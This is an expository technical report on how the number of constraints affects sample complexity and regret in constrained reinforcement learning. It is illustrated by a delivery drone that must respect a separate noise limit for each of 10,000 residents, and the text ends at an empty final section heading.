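# How the number of constraints affects sample complexity and regret in constrained reinforcement learning

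## Learning under one cost limit per person

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or control software, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep one or more costs, such as energy use or noise, below fixed thresholds. The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and its standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. In this report, m is the number of constraints.

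Some of the sharpest theoretical results cover a single constraint (m = 1). Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, leave the case of several constraints to future research. In practice, m can be large. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, point out that a communication network may need one constraint for each link's capacity and another for each data flow's delay.

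When a system's actions burden many people, its designer can cap the total burden or cap each person's burden separately. A per-person constraint limits the expected cost that the agent's policy imposes on one individual. Separate caps prevent one person from bearing nearly all of the burden, which can happen even when the total is low. However, they raise the number of constraints, m, to the number of people.

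For example, a delivery drone might serve a town of 100 zones. At each step it chooses one of 10 manoeuvres, such as flying to a neighbouring zone or hovering to lower a parcel, and a sortie lasts 20 steps. Deliveries earn reward. Each of the town's 10,000 residents has a limit on the expected noise they hear per sortie, so there are m = 10,000 constraints.

### The model and its linear program

Without the noise limits, the drone's task is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has S states, A actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state from the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. The drone's transitions are probabilistic because gusts may carry it into the wrong zone. In an episodic MDP, the agent acts for H steps and then starts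 again. For the drone, S = 100, A = 10 and H = 20.

A policy sets the probability of taking each action in every state at every step. Its value is the average total reward it earns in an episode. In an ordinary MDP, one can find the best policy by working backwards, choosing the best action in each state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on to the start. This policy needs no randomness because it uses a single action for each state and step.

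This method fails under cost limits. Whether the drone can make a noisy manoeuvre at step 15 without exceeding a limit depends on how much noise it makes under the rest of its policy, so the action in one state cannot be chosen separately from the others. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) note in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that the best policy of a CMDP may also have to randomise, and they follow Altman in using linear programming, the maximisation of a weighted sum under linear inequalities.

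This becomes possible when we describe a policy by its occupancy measure instead of by its choices. The occupancy measure records how often, in expectation, the policy visits each state-action pair. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) define q(h,s,a) as the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h. The drone's occupancy measure is a list of 20 × 100 × 10 = 20,000 numbers.

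Expected reward is then the sum of the entries of q, each multiplied by the reward for that state, action and step. Expected cost is calculated the same way. Suppose a resident hears one unit of noise for each step the drone spends over her zone and 0.3 units for each step over an adjoining one. If the policy averages half a step per sortie over her zone and three steps over the adjoining zones, her expected noise is 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 units. This policy would meet a limit of 2 but not a limit of 1. The limit applies to the average over sorties, so a single flight can exceed it.

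Write r for the reward, cᵢ for the cost to person i and bᵢ for that person's limit. The CMDP becomes:

maximise Σ q(h,s,a) · r(h,s,a)

subject to Σ q(h,s,a) · cᵢ(h,s,a) ≤ bᵢ for each i = 1, …, m

Both sums run over all steps, states and actions. The entries of q must also be non-negative and must fit together as a flow. At the first step they match the drone's starting position, and afterwards the probability of being in a zone equals the probability that the previous step's manoeuvres led there:

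Σ q(h+1,s′,a) over all a = Σ q(h,s,a) · P(s′ | h,s,a) over all s and a

Any q that meets these conditions corresponds to a policy. That policy takes action a in state s at step h with probability q(h,s,a) divided by the sum of q(h,s,·) over all actions.

For the drone, the program has 20,000 unknowns, 2,000 flow equations and 10,000 noise limits. Each additional resident adds one inequality but no unknowns, because residents don't affect how the drone moves. Some papers write the limits as lower bounds on a second kind of reward instead of upper bounds on a cost, which is equivalent once the signs are reversed.

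### Putting a price on each limit

Every linear program has a companion, its dual, in which constraints and unknowns trade places. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) writes out the dual for CMDPs, and it contains one new unknown for each cost limit. These unknowns are the Lagrange multipliers. A multiplier λᵢ acts as a price per unit of cost to person i. Subtracting the priced costs from the reward gives the Lagrangian, in which V is the value of policy π and Cᵢ its expected cost to person i:

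L(π, λ) = V(π) − Σ λᵢ · (Cᵢ(π) − bᵢ)

With the multipliers λᵢ fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with reward r − Σ λᵢcᵢ and no limits, which can be solved by backward induction. The hard part is finding the right multipliers. A primal-dual method alternates between improving the policy for the current multipliers and updating the multipliers. The update raises the multiplier for each limit that the policy breaks and lowers it for each limit that the policy meets with room to spare. Efroni and colleagues describe this as a game between the agent and the multipliers.

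*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of a CMDP with two constraints. An agent moves between three regions. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2 and, subject to that, as much time as possible in R0. Written as cost limits, the constraints are that time away from R1 may not exceed two-thirds of the total, and the same for R2. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, so that the agent spends exactly a third of its time in each region.

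Suppose we use a primal-dual method to find it. Apart from a constant, the reward for a step is 1 in R0, λ₁ in R1 and λ₂ in R2.

Both multipliers, λ₁ and λ₂, start at zero. The agent does best by moving back and forth between R0 and one other region, say R1, so it spends half its time in R1 and none in R2. The agent spends more time in R1 than required, but λ₁ is already zero and cannot fall. Because it spends too little time in R2, λ₂ rises. The agent now gets more reward in R2 than in R1, so it alternates between R0 and R2 instead, which lowers λ₂ a little and raises λ₁ by twice as much. The multipliers take turns rising in this way until they are close to 1. Once a multiplier passes 1, staying in its region gives more reward than returning to R0, so the agent stays there and the multiplier drops again.

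Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that an agent that keeps acting while the Lagrange multipliers keep changing will meet both requirements in the long run. Its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size of the multiplier updates.

The multipliers never lead the method to a single good policy where it could stop. At the correct multipliers, λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, every region yields 1 per step, so all policies tie, including one that stays in R1 and never visits R2. The blog essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the general reason. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, but a CMDP may not, so solving the ordinary MDP at the correct multipliers can return a policy that is wrong for the CMDP.

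A common remedy is to keep all the policies that the method produces along the way. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, run a fixed number of rounds and return a mixture policy, which picks one of the policies at random at the start and then follows it. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, explain that the standard method also oscillates around a solution when there are several constraints, while the mixture converges to a solution.

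This protection is slightly odd for people under the flight path, because their limits hold only on average over the random draw of a policy. The mixture may include a policy that hovers over one street for most of a sortie. The blog essay acknowledges that it can be hard to get people to accept randomisation where they expect decisions to be accountable and explicable.

### Samples, regret and two kinds of access

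So far, the transition probabilities and costs have been known. A learning agent has to estimate at least some of them from data, and theorists distinguish two ways of collecting it. With a generative model, which acts as a simulator, the learner can sample any state-action pair. For example, it can place the drone over zone 37, try manoeuvre 4, observe where the drone ends up, and repeat this as often as it likes. In online learning, the drone starts from its depot and collects data only from the places it flies to. Learning about a remote zone then requires a policy that reaches it, and the residents hear every training flight.

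Sample complexity is the number of samples or episodes a method needs to output a policy within a stated error with a stated probability. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues define it for CMDPs with an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's reward must come within ε of the best achievable, and none of the m costs may exceed its limit by more than ε. Because δ covers all the residents together, the method fails if even one resident's cost exceeds its limit by more than ε.

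That definition uses relaxed feasibility, under which the returned policy may exceed each limit by a small ε. Under strict feasibility, which allows no excess, the difficulty of learning depends on the Slater slack ζ, the largest margin by which a single policy can satisfy all the constraints.

Under relaxed feasibility with a single constraint, Liu and colleagues proved that an online learner needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. No method can do better in the worst case even without constraints, so adding one constraint does not increase the worst-case number of episodes, up to those factors. For the drone, SAH³ is 8 million, so if its reward per sortie lies between 0 and 20 and an error of 1 is tolerable, the formula gives about 8 million sorties. This worst-case figure is already large with only one resident's limit.

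Sample complexity concerns only the final policy, while regret measures performance throughout learning. Regret is the total reward lost over K episodes compared with the best policy that meets the constraints. If it grows more slowly than K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. In a CMDP, regret can be negative for a while, because a policy that breaks the limits may earn more than the best policy that keeps them. Researchers therefore also report the total excess cost, either as weak violation, which lets costs below the limit in one episode offset costs above it in another, or as strong violation, which does not.

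### Ten thousand coins

Estimating the biases of coins is the simplest example of why the number of people affects how much data is needed, because it involves no states or actions. Each coin has an unknown probability of landing heads, called its bias. The task is to estimate every bias to within 0.05, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are that accurate.

For one coin, we can use a concentration inequality, which bounds how far an average of random observations is likely to be from its true mean. The best known is Hoeffding's, from 1963. In the form that *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm* (2017) uses, the average of n independent observations between 0 and 1 exceeds its mean by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) or more with probability at most δ. The same bound holds for the probability that the average falls below its mean by that much.

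An estimate can be too high or too low, so each case gets half of the 5% allowance, or δ = 0.025. Setting the deviation to 0.05 and solving for n gives ln(40)/0.005, or about 738 flips.

With 10,000 coins, 738 flips of each are no longer enough. The bound still allows every coin a 5% chance of a bad estimate, and 5% of 10,000 is 500 bad estimates. To cover all the coins at once one uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If each coin gets an allowance of 5% divided by 10,000, the sum over all coins is again 5%. The number of flips per coin becomes

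n = ln(2m/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²)

which for m = 10,000 is about 2,580. Ten thousand times as many coins need only three and a half times as many flips each. A hundred coins need 1,659 flips each and a million need 3,501, because every hundredfold increase in m adds the same 921 flips. The chance of a large error falls exponentially as the flips accumulate, so a much smaller allowance costs little, and m enters through its logarithm.

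HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues do the same for CMDPs. They bound the error for the reward and for each cost separately, then combine the bounds with a union bound. They say this is why the number of constraints appears only inside a logarithm in their result.

The union bound does not require the errors to be independent, so it still holds in the drone example, where neighbours hear the same flights and a misjudged gust affects all of them at once. But correlation can also make the bound loose. If two residents' noise levels rise and fall together, the bound counts nearly the same risk twice.

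The total amount of data also depends on how the coins are flipped, because the figure of 2,580 is per coin. If one throw tosses all 10,000 coins and shows every result, 2,580 throws are enough. If someone has to flip each coin separately, the total is almost 26 million flips, and it grows slightly faster than m.

### From one resident to ten thousand

The drone's problem contains both situations. The way the drone moves through the town is the same for all residents, so each sortie adds to what it knows about that movement. The noise in a particular bedroom affects one person, and a sortie may or may not reveal it. Vaswani and colleagues assume that the learner knows the costs in advance, arguing that they are easier to learn than the transitions. This assumption is mild for the single cost function in their paper, but it needs to be re-examined when there are 10,000.

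Besides requiring more data, each further limit may leave the drone less room to fly, add to the reward lost and the noise inflicted while it learns, or lengthen the computation that turns estimates into a policy. For each of these effects, the question is whether it grows with m and, if so, how fast. Suppose learning with one resident requires 8 million sorties. With 10,000 residents, it would require about 28 million if the requirement grew at the same rate as the flips per coin, 800 million if it grew with the square root of m, and 80 billion if it grew in proportion to m.

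## Estimating every person's cost from the same data

If a known formula gives the noise in each home from the drone's zone and manoeuvre, a learner that knows how the drone moves can predict the noise for all 10,000 residents. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues analysed this case, and their bound grows only with the logarithm of m. Their learner knows the reward and all m cost functions in advance, so it has to estimate only the transition probabilities.

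### A set of plausible models

The simpler of their two methods uses a generative model to sample every manoeuvre in every zone n times, and counts where the drone ends up. The estimate P̂(s′|s,a) is the fraction of the n samples of action a in state s that led to state s′.

In an ordinary MDP, the learner could now compute the best policy as if these estimates were exact. This is risky when there are cost limits. If the estimates slightly overstate the strength of the gusts, the linear program may have no solution, even though a policy that meets every limit exists.

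To avoid this, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues keep a whole set of models, called a confidence set. A model belongs to the set if each of its transition probabilities lies within a margin β of the estimate:

β = min{ √(2P̂(1−P̂)L/n) + 2L/(3n), √(L/(2n)) }, with L = log(4/δ_P)

The term √(L/(2n)) comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The longer term comes from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the estimated variance and gives a narrower margin for probabilities near 0 or 1. The chance of error allowed for a single interval is δ_P = δ/(12(m+2)S²AH), so each additional resident makes δ_P smaller and the margins wider.

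The number of residents has a slight effect on the margin. Suppose the learner tries manoeuvre 4 over zone 37 10,000 times, and a gust carries the drone into zone 52 in 200 of them, so the estimated probability is 0.02. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.011 if the town has one resident and 0.013 if it has 10,000.

The learner then picks a policy and a model from the set together, choosing the pair with the highest reward among those that meet all the limits. This is no longer a linear program in the occupancy measure, because it multiplies unknown transition probabilities by unknown visit frequencies. The remedy is to make each product an unknown of its own. Let q(h,s,a,s′) be the probability that at step h the drone is in state s, takes action a and moves to s′. The margins become linear inequalities:

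(P̂ − β) · Σ q(h,s,a,y) ≤ q(h,s,a,s′) ≤ (P̂ + β) · Σ q(h,s,a,y)

Both sums run over all next states y. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues call the result an extended linear program. For the drone, this program has 2 million unknowns instead of 20,000. It has 4 million inequalities for the margins, compared with 10,000 for the noise limits.

The true model lies in the confidence set with high probability. When it does, the best policy for that model is one of the candidates, so the program has a solution and its predicted reward is at least as high as the best achievable reward.

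### Where the logarithm comes from

The rest of the proof limits how wrong the prediction can be. For any policy, the reward under the chosen model differs from the real reward by at most √(32·S·H³·L/n), and the same holds for each cost. The method may overrate its own policy by this amount and underrate the best policy by the same amount, so it loses at most twice the error in reward. Its policy meets every limit under the chosen model, so in reality it exceeds each limit by at most the error. Setting twice the error equal to ε and solving for n gives the total number of samples over all state-action pairs:

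(256/ε²) · S² · A · H³ · log(12(m+2)SAH/δ)

The factor m + 2 comes from a union bound over the reward and the m costs, as with the coins.

When the costs are known, this logarithm of m is unnecessary, because every failure event in the proof is an error in a transition estimate. Once all the estimates lie within their margins, the error bound holds for every cost function with values between 0 and 1, so the union bound over residents counts the same event 10,000 times. Reward-free exploration builds on this fact to prepare the learner for any cost function specified later.

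For the drone with δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 16.5 for one resident and 24.6 for 10,000, so the bound grows by half. The coins needed three and a half times as many flips. The drone's bound grows less because its logarithm already includes the numbers of states, actions and steps when m = 1.

The bound is very large in absolute terms. The theorem applies only if ε is below (2/9)·√(H/S), which is about 0.099 for the drone. At ε = 0.09, the bound is about 420 trillion simulated manoeuvres for one resident and 620 trillion for 10,000. At the same ε, the rate that Liu and colleagues proved for a single constraint gives about a billion sorties, or 20 billion manoeuvres. Part of the gap arises because their rate leaves out constants and logarithms, and another part because the bound has a factor of S² where theirs has S.

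HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues also give an online method, which recomputes the confidence set and the policy before each episode. With probability at least 1 − δ, its policy is within ε of the best reward and of every limit in all but about

(S²AH²/ε²) · log((m+1)/δ)

episodes, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors. For the drone at ε = 0.09, the fraction alone is about 5 billion sorties. The theorem does not cap the noise in those sorties, nor does it guarantee that they all come early.

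HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues used only one constraint in each experiment, so their experiments do not test the dependence on m. An agent crossed a 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 grid with a limit on moves to the right, or a 3 × 3 grid with one square to avoid. Both methods reached the best achievable reward within the 5,000 to 12,000 samples plotted. The theorem would require well over 15 million samples for a 3 × 3 grid, so it is a poor guide to how much data an easy problem needs.

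### When the costs have to be measured

We may not have a formula for the noise in 10,000 bedrooms. Suppose instead that every home has a microphone, and each recording varies with the weather and with whether a window is open. The learner must then also estimate the costs from these recordings.

This hardly matters for one cost function. The drone's transition model has S²A = 100,000 probabilities, and a cost function adds only SA = 1,000 numbers. But m cost functions add SA·m numbers, which is more than the number of transition probabilities once m exceeds S. With 10,000 residents, there are 10 million cost values.

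*Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) studies what this does to sample complexity. The learner first explores without seeing any rewards. It then receives m tasks, each with its own reward function, and has to find a good policy for each one. For every step it took while exploring, it gets a random sample of each task's reward, but it never sees the reward functions. For the drone, this is like leaving 10,000 microphones on during the training flights and listening to the recordings later.

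Their algorithm, UCBZero, keeps a table with a score for every manoeuvre in every zone at every step. All scores start at H, and the drone always takes the manoeuvre with the highest score. After each move, the algorithm shifts the score towards a bonus plus the best score available in the zone where the drone landed. On the t-th visit the bonus is proportional to

√(H³(log m + ι)/t)

where ι collects the other logarithmic terms. Since the table contains no rewards, a score stays high only if the manoeuvre leads, perhaps several steps later, to places that the drone has seldom visited. Zhang and colleagues proved that the drone keeps returning to every zone it can reach with reasonable probability. Zones that it can hardly reach get few visits, but they also have little effect on the value of any policy.

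In the second phase UCBZero replays the recorded flights once for each task. It fills a new table in the same way, with the recorded rewards included and half the bonus, and returns a mixture of the policies that this table recommends along the way. The proof shows that the error in any task's table is never larger than the corresponding error in the exploration table, so one round of exploration serves all tasks. It takes at most about

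log(m) · H⁵SA/ε²

episodes. Exploring separately for each task would multiply the number of episodes by m.

Later work reduced H⁵ to H³ for learners that receive the reward functions themselves after exploring. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) proved a bound of H³SA/ε², up to logarithmic factors, when the number of reward functions is at most polynomial in S, A and H. The full bound has a second term, H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, so it matches the best possible rate for a single known reward only when ε is very small. For the drone, the second term is larger unless ε is below about one eight-trillionth. Ridel and Cohen reduced this term to H⁴S²A/ε, which raises the threshold to 0.0005, but that is still far more precision than a noise limit needs.

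### Why the logarithm is unavoidable

Zhang and colleagues also proved that any method for their problem needs at least about log(m)·H²SA/ε² episodes. A simple example shows why the bound depends on m. Suppose a manoeuvre is audible in a resident's bedroom half the time. The chance that 13 recordings are all silent is 1 in 8,192, which is negligible for a single resident. With 10,000 such residents and independent recordings, the chance that at least one has 13 silent recordings is about 70%. Her data would look exactly like those of someone who never hears the drone. Keeping that chance small takes more recordings, and the number required grows with log m.

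The full bound uses an environment in which the next state is random whatever the agent does. The learner knows this, so it only has to learn the rewards. The problem splits into SH separate choices among A actions, one for each state and step, and each choice must be accurate to about ε/H. Each choice therefore requires on the order of log(m)·AH²/ε² observations. An episode provides H observations, so the total is log(m)·H²SA/ε² episodes.

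The result concerns m tasks with a separate policy for each, while the drone needs one policy that suits everybody, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose each resident hears a profitable route on half of all flights, which is just within the limits, except that one unknown resident may hear it slightly more often. Among 10,000 independent sets of recordings, some will look too noisy by chance. To tell whether the exceptional resident exists, the learner needs enough flights for her average to stand out from the highest of the other 9,999, and the number of flights needed also grows with log m. If neighbours' recordings rise and fall together, fewer flights may be enough.

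HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues state that extending their method to unknown costs is straightforward. The drone example supports this, provided that every visit yields a recording from every home. If half of ε = 0.09 is allowed for errors in the cost estimates, each estimate must be accurate to 0.045/20 = 0.00225, because errors can add up over the 20 steps. If the noise per step lies between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, this accuracy takes about 1 million visits to each state-action pair for one resident and 2 million for 10,000. Both are far below the 620 billion visits to each pair that the theorem already requires to learn the transitions.

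### One policy for everyone

A primal-dual method for a CMDP has to plan for weighted sums of the costs, and the multipliers can take infinitely many values, so an algorithm that shares data among many tasks does not automatically solve the CMDP. Miryoosefi and Jin (2021), in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that a guarantee for separate tasks extends to all weightings if one covers them with a fine grid and adapts the proof. But a grid with k values for each of the m multipliers has kᵐ points, so treating each point as a task makes the logarithm of the number of tasks m·log k, which is proportional to m.

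Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, ran into this growth. They studied CMDPs without a fixed end, in which later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, so that 1/(1−γ) plays the role of H. With a generative model and relaxed feasibility, their primal-dual method needs about

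m · SA/((1−γ)³ε²)

samples. Compared with the result of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, this bound has one factor of S fewer but m in place of log m. Buckley and colleagues consider this a good trade for most applications, because people usually design constraints by hand and m is far smaller than S. Per-person constraints reverse the comparison. The drone has 100 zones and 10,000 residents, so, leaving aside constants and logarithms, a factor of m is 100 times as large as a factor of S. Buckley and colleagues name a logarithmic dependence on m under relaxed feasibility as a goal for future work.

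### Is the number of constraints "not a major concern"?

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues conclude from their bound that the number of constraints is "not a major concern" when learning an unknown CMDP. Their argument relies on shared observations, a fixed state space, tolerance for small violations and a feasible problem. An engineer who limits the load on each link of a network often has shared observations, because the same measurements show the load on every link. In the town, shared observations require a formula for the noise or a working microphone in every home. If each flight reveals the noise for only a few residents, the total amount of data needed can grow in proportion to m, as with the 26 million separate coin flips.

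The bound also treats S as fixed while m grows, which is doubtful in one of the paper's own examples, a communication network with a delay limit for each data flow. Each flow has a queue, and the number of packets waiting in it would normally be part of the state. If each queue can hold up to nine packets, m queues have 10ᵐ possible states, so the factor S² grows exponentially with the number of flows. The drone example has a milder version of this problem. With only 100 zones, the model cannot distinguish between flights over neighbouring houses. Giving each resident a separate zone would raise S to 10,000, and the factor S² would make the bound 10,000 times larger.

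Relaxed feasibility matters more as m grows, because the policy may exceed every limit by ε. At ε = 0.09 the excess is small for each resident but can add up to 900 units of noise per sortie across the town. To hold the total excess to 0.09, the designers would have to divide ε by 10,000, which would multiply the number of samples by 100 million because the bound contains 1/ε². Strict feasibility removes the excess, but the number of samples then depends on the Slater slack, as Vaswani and colleagues proved for one constraint.

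Finally, they assume that some policy meets all the limits. Every additional limit makes this less likely. If one resident lives beside the depot and the noise of take-off alone exceeds her limit, no policy is feasible, even if the limits of the other 9,999 residents could be met.

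## Why the growth can stop at the number of states

Once a learner knows the transitions accurately enough for every possible cost function, it can handle additional constraints without collecting more data, provided that it knows their cost functions. The amount of data needed to learn the transitions this accurately depends on the number of states, S, and not on the number of constraints, m.

The coin formula shows why. Consider one manoeuvre in one zone, after which a gust may carry the drone into any of the 100 zones. Suppose a resident hears the drone only in certain zones. The learner has to estimate the probability that the drone ends up in one of them, which is like estimating the bias of a coin, so 738 tries give an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. More residents mean more sets of zones to check, but 100 zones have only 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. With m = 2¹⁰⁰, the formula gives

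ln(2 × 2¹⁰⁰/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 14,600

tries. That is 20 times as many as for one resident, and no further resident can raise it. The logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰ is about 69, and in general the logarithm of the number of subsets is proportional to S. The same 14,600 tries also cover noise levels between 0 and 1, because any such cost function is an average of all-or-nothing ones.

For 10,000 residents, the formula gave only 2,580 tries, so logarithmic growth in m still requires fewer tries here. But the learner also has to predict the noise over the rest of the flight under a policy it chooses after seeing the data, which makes it harder to keep the growth logarithmic.

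### Exploring before anyone names the costs

Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues formalised this kind of learning in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). As with UCBZero, the agent explores without seeing any rewards. But afterwards it must, with high probability, be able to find a policy within ε of the best for every possible reward function, not only for m given tasks.

According to Ridel and Cohen, the method of Jin and colleagues gives the agent artificial rewards for visiting particular state-action pairs. The agent learns policies that reach the different parts of the environment, then collects data by sampling from these policies. This takes about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes when ε is small.

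Ridel and Cohen instead look for a single exploration policy. Ideally, its occupancy measure q* would maximise the sum of the logarithms of all visit probabilities. The logarithm discourages neglect: doubling a visit probability from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the sum as much as doubling one from 0.2 to 0.4. They show that the occupancy measure q of any other policy then satisfies

Σ q(h,s,a) / q*(h,s,a) ≤ SAH

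where the sum runs over all steps, states and actions. For the drone, SAH is 20,000. If a later policy has a 50% chance of making a certain manoeuvre over a certain zone at step 15, the exploration policy does the same at least 25 times per million sorties. The learner can't compute q* exactly because it doesn't know the transitions. Ridel and Cohen approximate it with one run of an online learning algorithm on a sequence of specially built rewards, setting aside states that are very hard to reach.

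Ménard and colleagues showed in 2021 that reward-free exploration needs at most about H³S²A/ε² episodes. Ridel and Cohen proved that no method can do better in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, when the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. The rate for a list of polynomially many cost functions was H³SA/ε², so preparing for any number of cost functions multiplies the rate by S.

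For the drone at ε = 0.09, the rates are about 100 billion sorties for arbitrary cost functions and 1 billion for a limited list. The list of 10,000 residents counts as limited because 10,000 is S². However, the second term in Ridel and Cohen's bound for a limited list is about 180 billion sorties at this ε, so the bound for arbitrary cost functions is smaller.

The drawback of reward-free exploration for the residents is that the drone ignores their noise limits while it tries to visit every zone it can reach.

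### The smaller of m and S

It is easier for a learner to prepare for weighted sums of m known cost functions than for any possible cost function. *Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu, Braverman and Yang, 2020) quantifies the difference for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent has m reward functions and a preference vector assigns them non-negative weights that sum to 1. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose passengers may prefer a steady ride or fast acceleration.

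In what they call preference-free exploration, the agent explores without knowing the weights and must afterwards be able to find a policy within ε of the best for any weights. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, this takes about

min{m, S} · H³SA/ε²

episodes for small ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the drone at ε = 0.09, this rate is 1 billion sorties for one resident, 10 billion for ten and 100 billion for a hundred. It is still 100 billion for 10,000 residents.

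The proof obtains the minimum by covering an infinite set with a finite one in two ways. When the learner plans backwards, it needs to know each manoeuvre's average future reward over the zones where the drone might end up. The future rewards from all S zones form a list of S numbers called a value function. For one fixed preference vector, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the average future reward. A union bound can't cover all preference vectors directly because there are infinitely many. But if the weights change by a total of ε/H, the best achievable reward changes by at most ε. The union bound therefore only needs to cover a finite set of vectors, chosen so that every preference vector is within ε/H of one of them. A set of (3H/ε)ᵐ vectors is enough, and the logarithm of that number is m · ln(3H/ε).

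One can also cover the value functions instead of the preferences. Each value function is a list of S numbers between 0 and H, so about (3H/ε)^S lists are enough, and the logarithm is S · ln(3H/ε). At ε = 0.09, ln(3H/ε) is about 6.5. For 10,000 residents, the logarithm is about 65,000 if one covers preferences and 650 if one covers value functions. Both bounds are valid, so the learner can use the smaller one.

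Wu and colleagues build this into their algorithm as a bonus proportional to √(min{m,S} · H²/n) for an action the agent has tried n times. During exploration they set all the preference weights to zero, so only the bonuses guide the agent, as in UCBZero.

Wu and colleagues also point out an error in the proof of the UCBZero bound of log(m) · H⁵SA/ε² for m separate tasks. They explain that covering all value functions repairs the proof but adds a factor of S to the bound. Their own algorithm avoids this factor and needs about log(m) · H⁴SA/ε² episodes for m separate tasks when the transition probabilities may vary by step.

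### Does a fixed CMDP really need the extra data?

Wu and colleagues proved that preference-free exploration requires at least about min{m,S} · H²SA/ε² episodes in the worst case. They started from the difficult environments that Jin and colleagues built for reward-free exploration and applied the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a set of points can be mapped into fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them. The resulting environments have only m reward functions but are still hard to prepare for.

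They have a similar result for online learning. Before each episode, an adversary picks a preference vector and shows it to the agent. Regret compares the agent's reward with that of an ideal agent that uses the best policy for each new preference. Over K episodes, the best possible regret is about

√(min{m,S} · H²SAK)

up to logarithmic factors. A simulation with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode showed regret rising with the number of objectives, which ranged from 1 to 30. This is weak evidence that more objectives make learning harder. The preferences were random instead of adversarial, and the algorithm's bonus increases with the number of objectives up to S, so some of the rise may come from extra exploration.

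These lower bounds don't directly apply to a CMDP with m constraints. An adversary can keep switching to preferences for which the agent's data is poor, and an agent that explores in advance has to be ready for all of them. In a CMDP, the reward, costs and limits stay the same. A primal-dual method changes the multipliers, but the learner controls those changes and needs to find only one good policy. Wu and colleagues point out this difference and note that learning with several objectives is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning if the preferences are fixed or come from a fixed distribution.

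For instance, if all 10,000 noise limits are so loose that the most profitable policy easily meets them, the right multipliers are all zero, and the learner does not need to know the best policy for every other weighting of the residents. The adversarial result does not show that a fixed CMDP requires min{m,S} times as much data, because it does not include a case in which the limits themselves force the learner to be accurate in many directions at once.

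### A grid of multipliers

With one constraint and relaxed feasibility, Vaswani et al. and Liu et al. both achieve a factor of SA instead of S²A by restricting the multiplier to a grid.

The learner uses the same data to choose a policy and to predict how noisy that policy will be. Among the many possible policies, it may therefore choose one that looks quiet only because the data understates a gust. In an ordinary MDP, backward planning largely avoids this problem because the plan for the later steps depends only on the data for those steps, so errors in the data for the current step can't affect it. A noise limit removes this independence, because whether a policy meets the limit depends on the data for all steps together.

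Fixing the multiplier would make backward planning possible again. But the learner also computes the multiplier from the data, and it could take any value up to a maximum U. The algorithms in both papers therefore round it to the nearest point on the grid 0, ε₁, 2ε₁, …, U after each update. A union bound then covers every multiplier the algorithm could use.

Vaswani and colleagues, like Buckley and colleagues, study CMDPs without a fixed end. With 1/(1−γ) = 20 and ε = 0.09, their parameters give a grid of about 7 billion points. The natural logarithm of that number is only about 23. With the drone's numbers of states and actions and δ = 0.05, the whole logarithmic factor in their bound is about 76, so the grid accounts for less than a third of it.

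With 10,000 multipliers at the same spacing, the logarithm would be about 226,000, and the number of samples would be 3,000 times as large as for one constraint. This is the source of the factor m that Buckley and colleagues encountered. Vaswani and colleagues remark that m unknown constraint functions would raise the sample complexity only by a factor of log(m + 1), but their remark covers only estimating the functions, not the larger grid.

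A learner with thousands of constraints can use less data without the grid. Vaswani and colleagues note that about S²A/((1−γ)³ε²) samples let it estimate all the transition probabilities accurately enough to use any CMDP planning method. The same data then works for any number of known cost functions. For the drone, the extra factor of S is 100, compared with 3,000 for the grid. The grid still needs less data when there are few constraints, so if the learner chooses the better method, the amount of data again grows with m only up to a point set by S.

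The online case is less clear. The union bound of Liu and colleagues adds the logarithm of the grid size to a term of order SAH, which is 20,000 for the drone. If the same calculation worked for several constraints, 10,000 multipliers would add to this term instead of multiplying it, and the amount of data needed would rise by much less than a factor of m. However, the algorithm recomputes its multiplier whenever it updates its model of the environment, which can happen about SAH · log K times. If a proof for several constraints had to allow for a new grid point at every update, m would multiply the whole term.

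### Turning exploration into a policy that meets the limits

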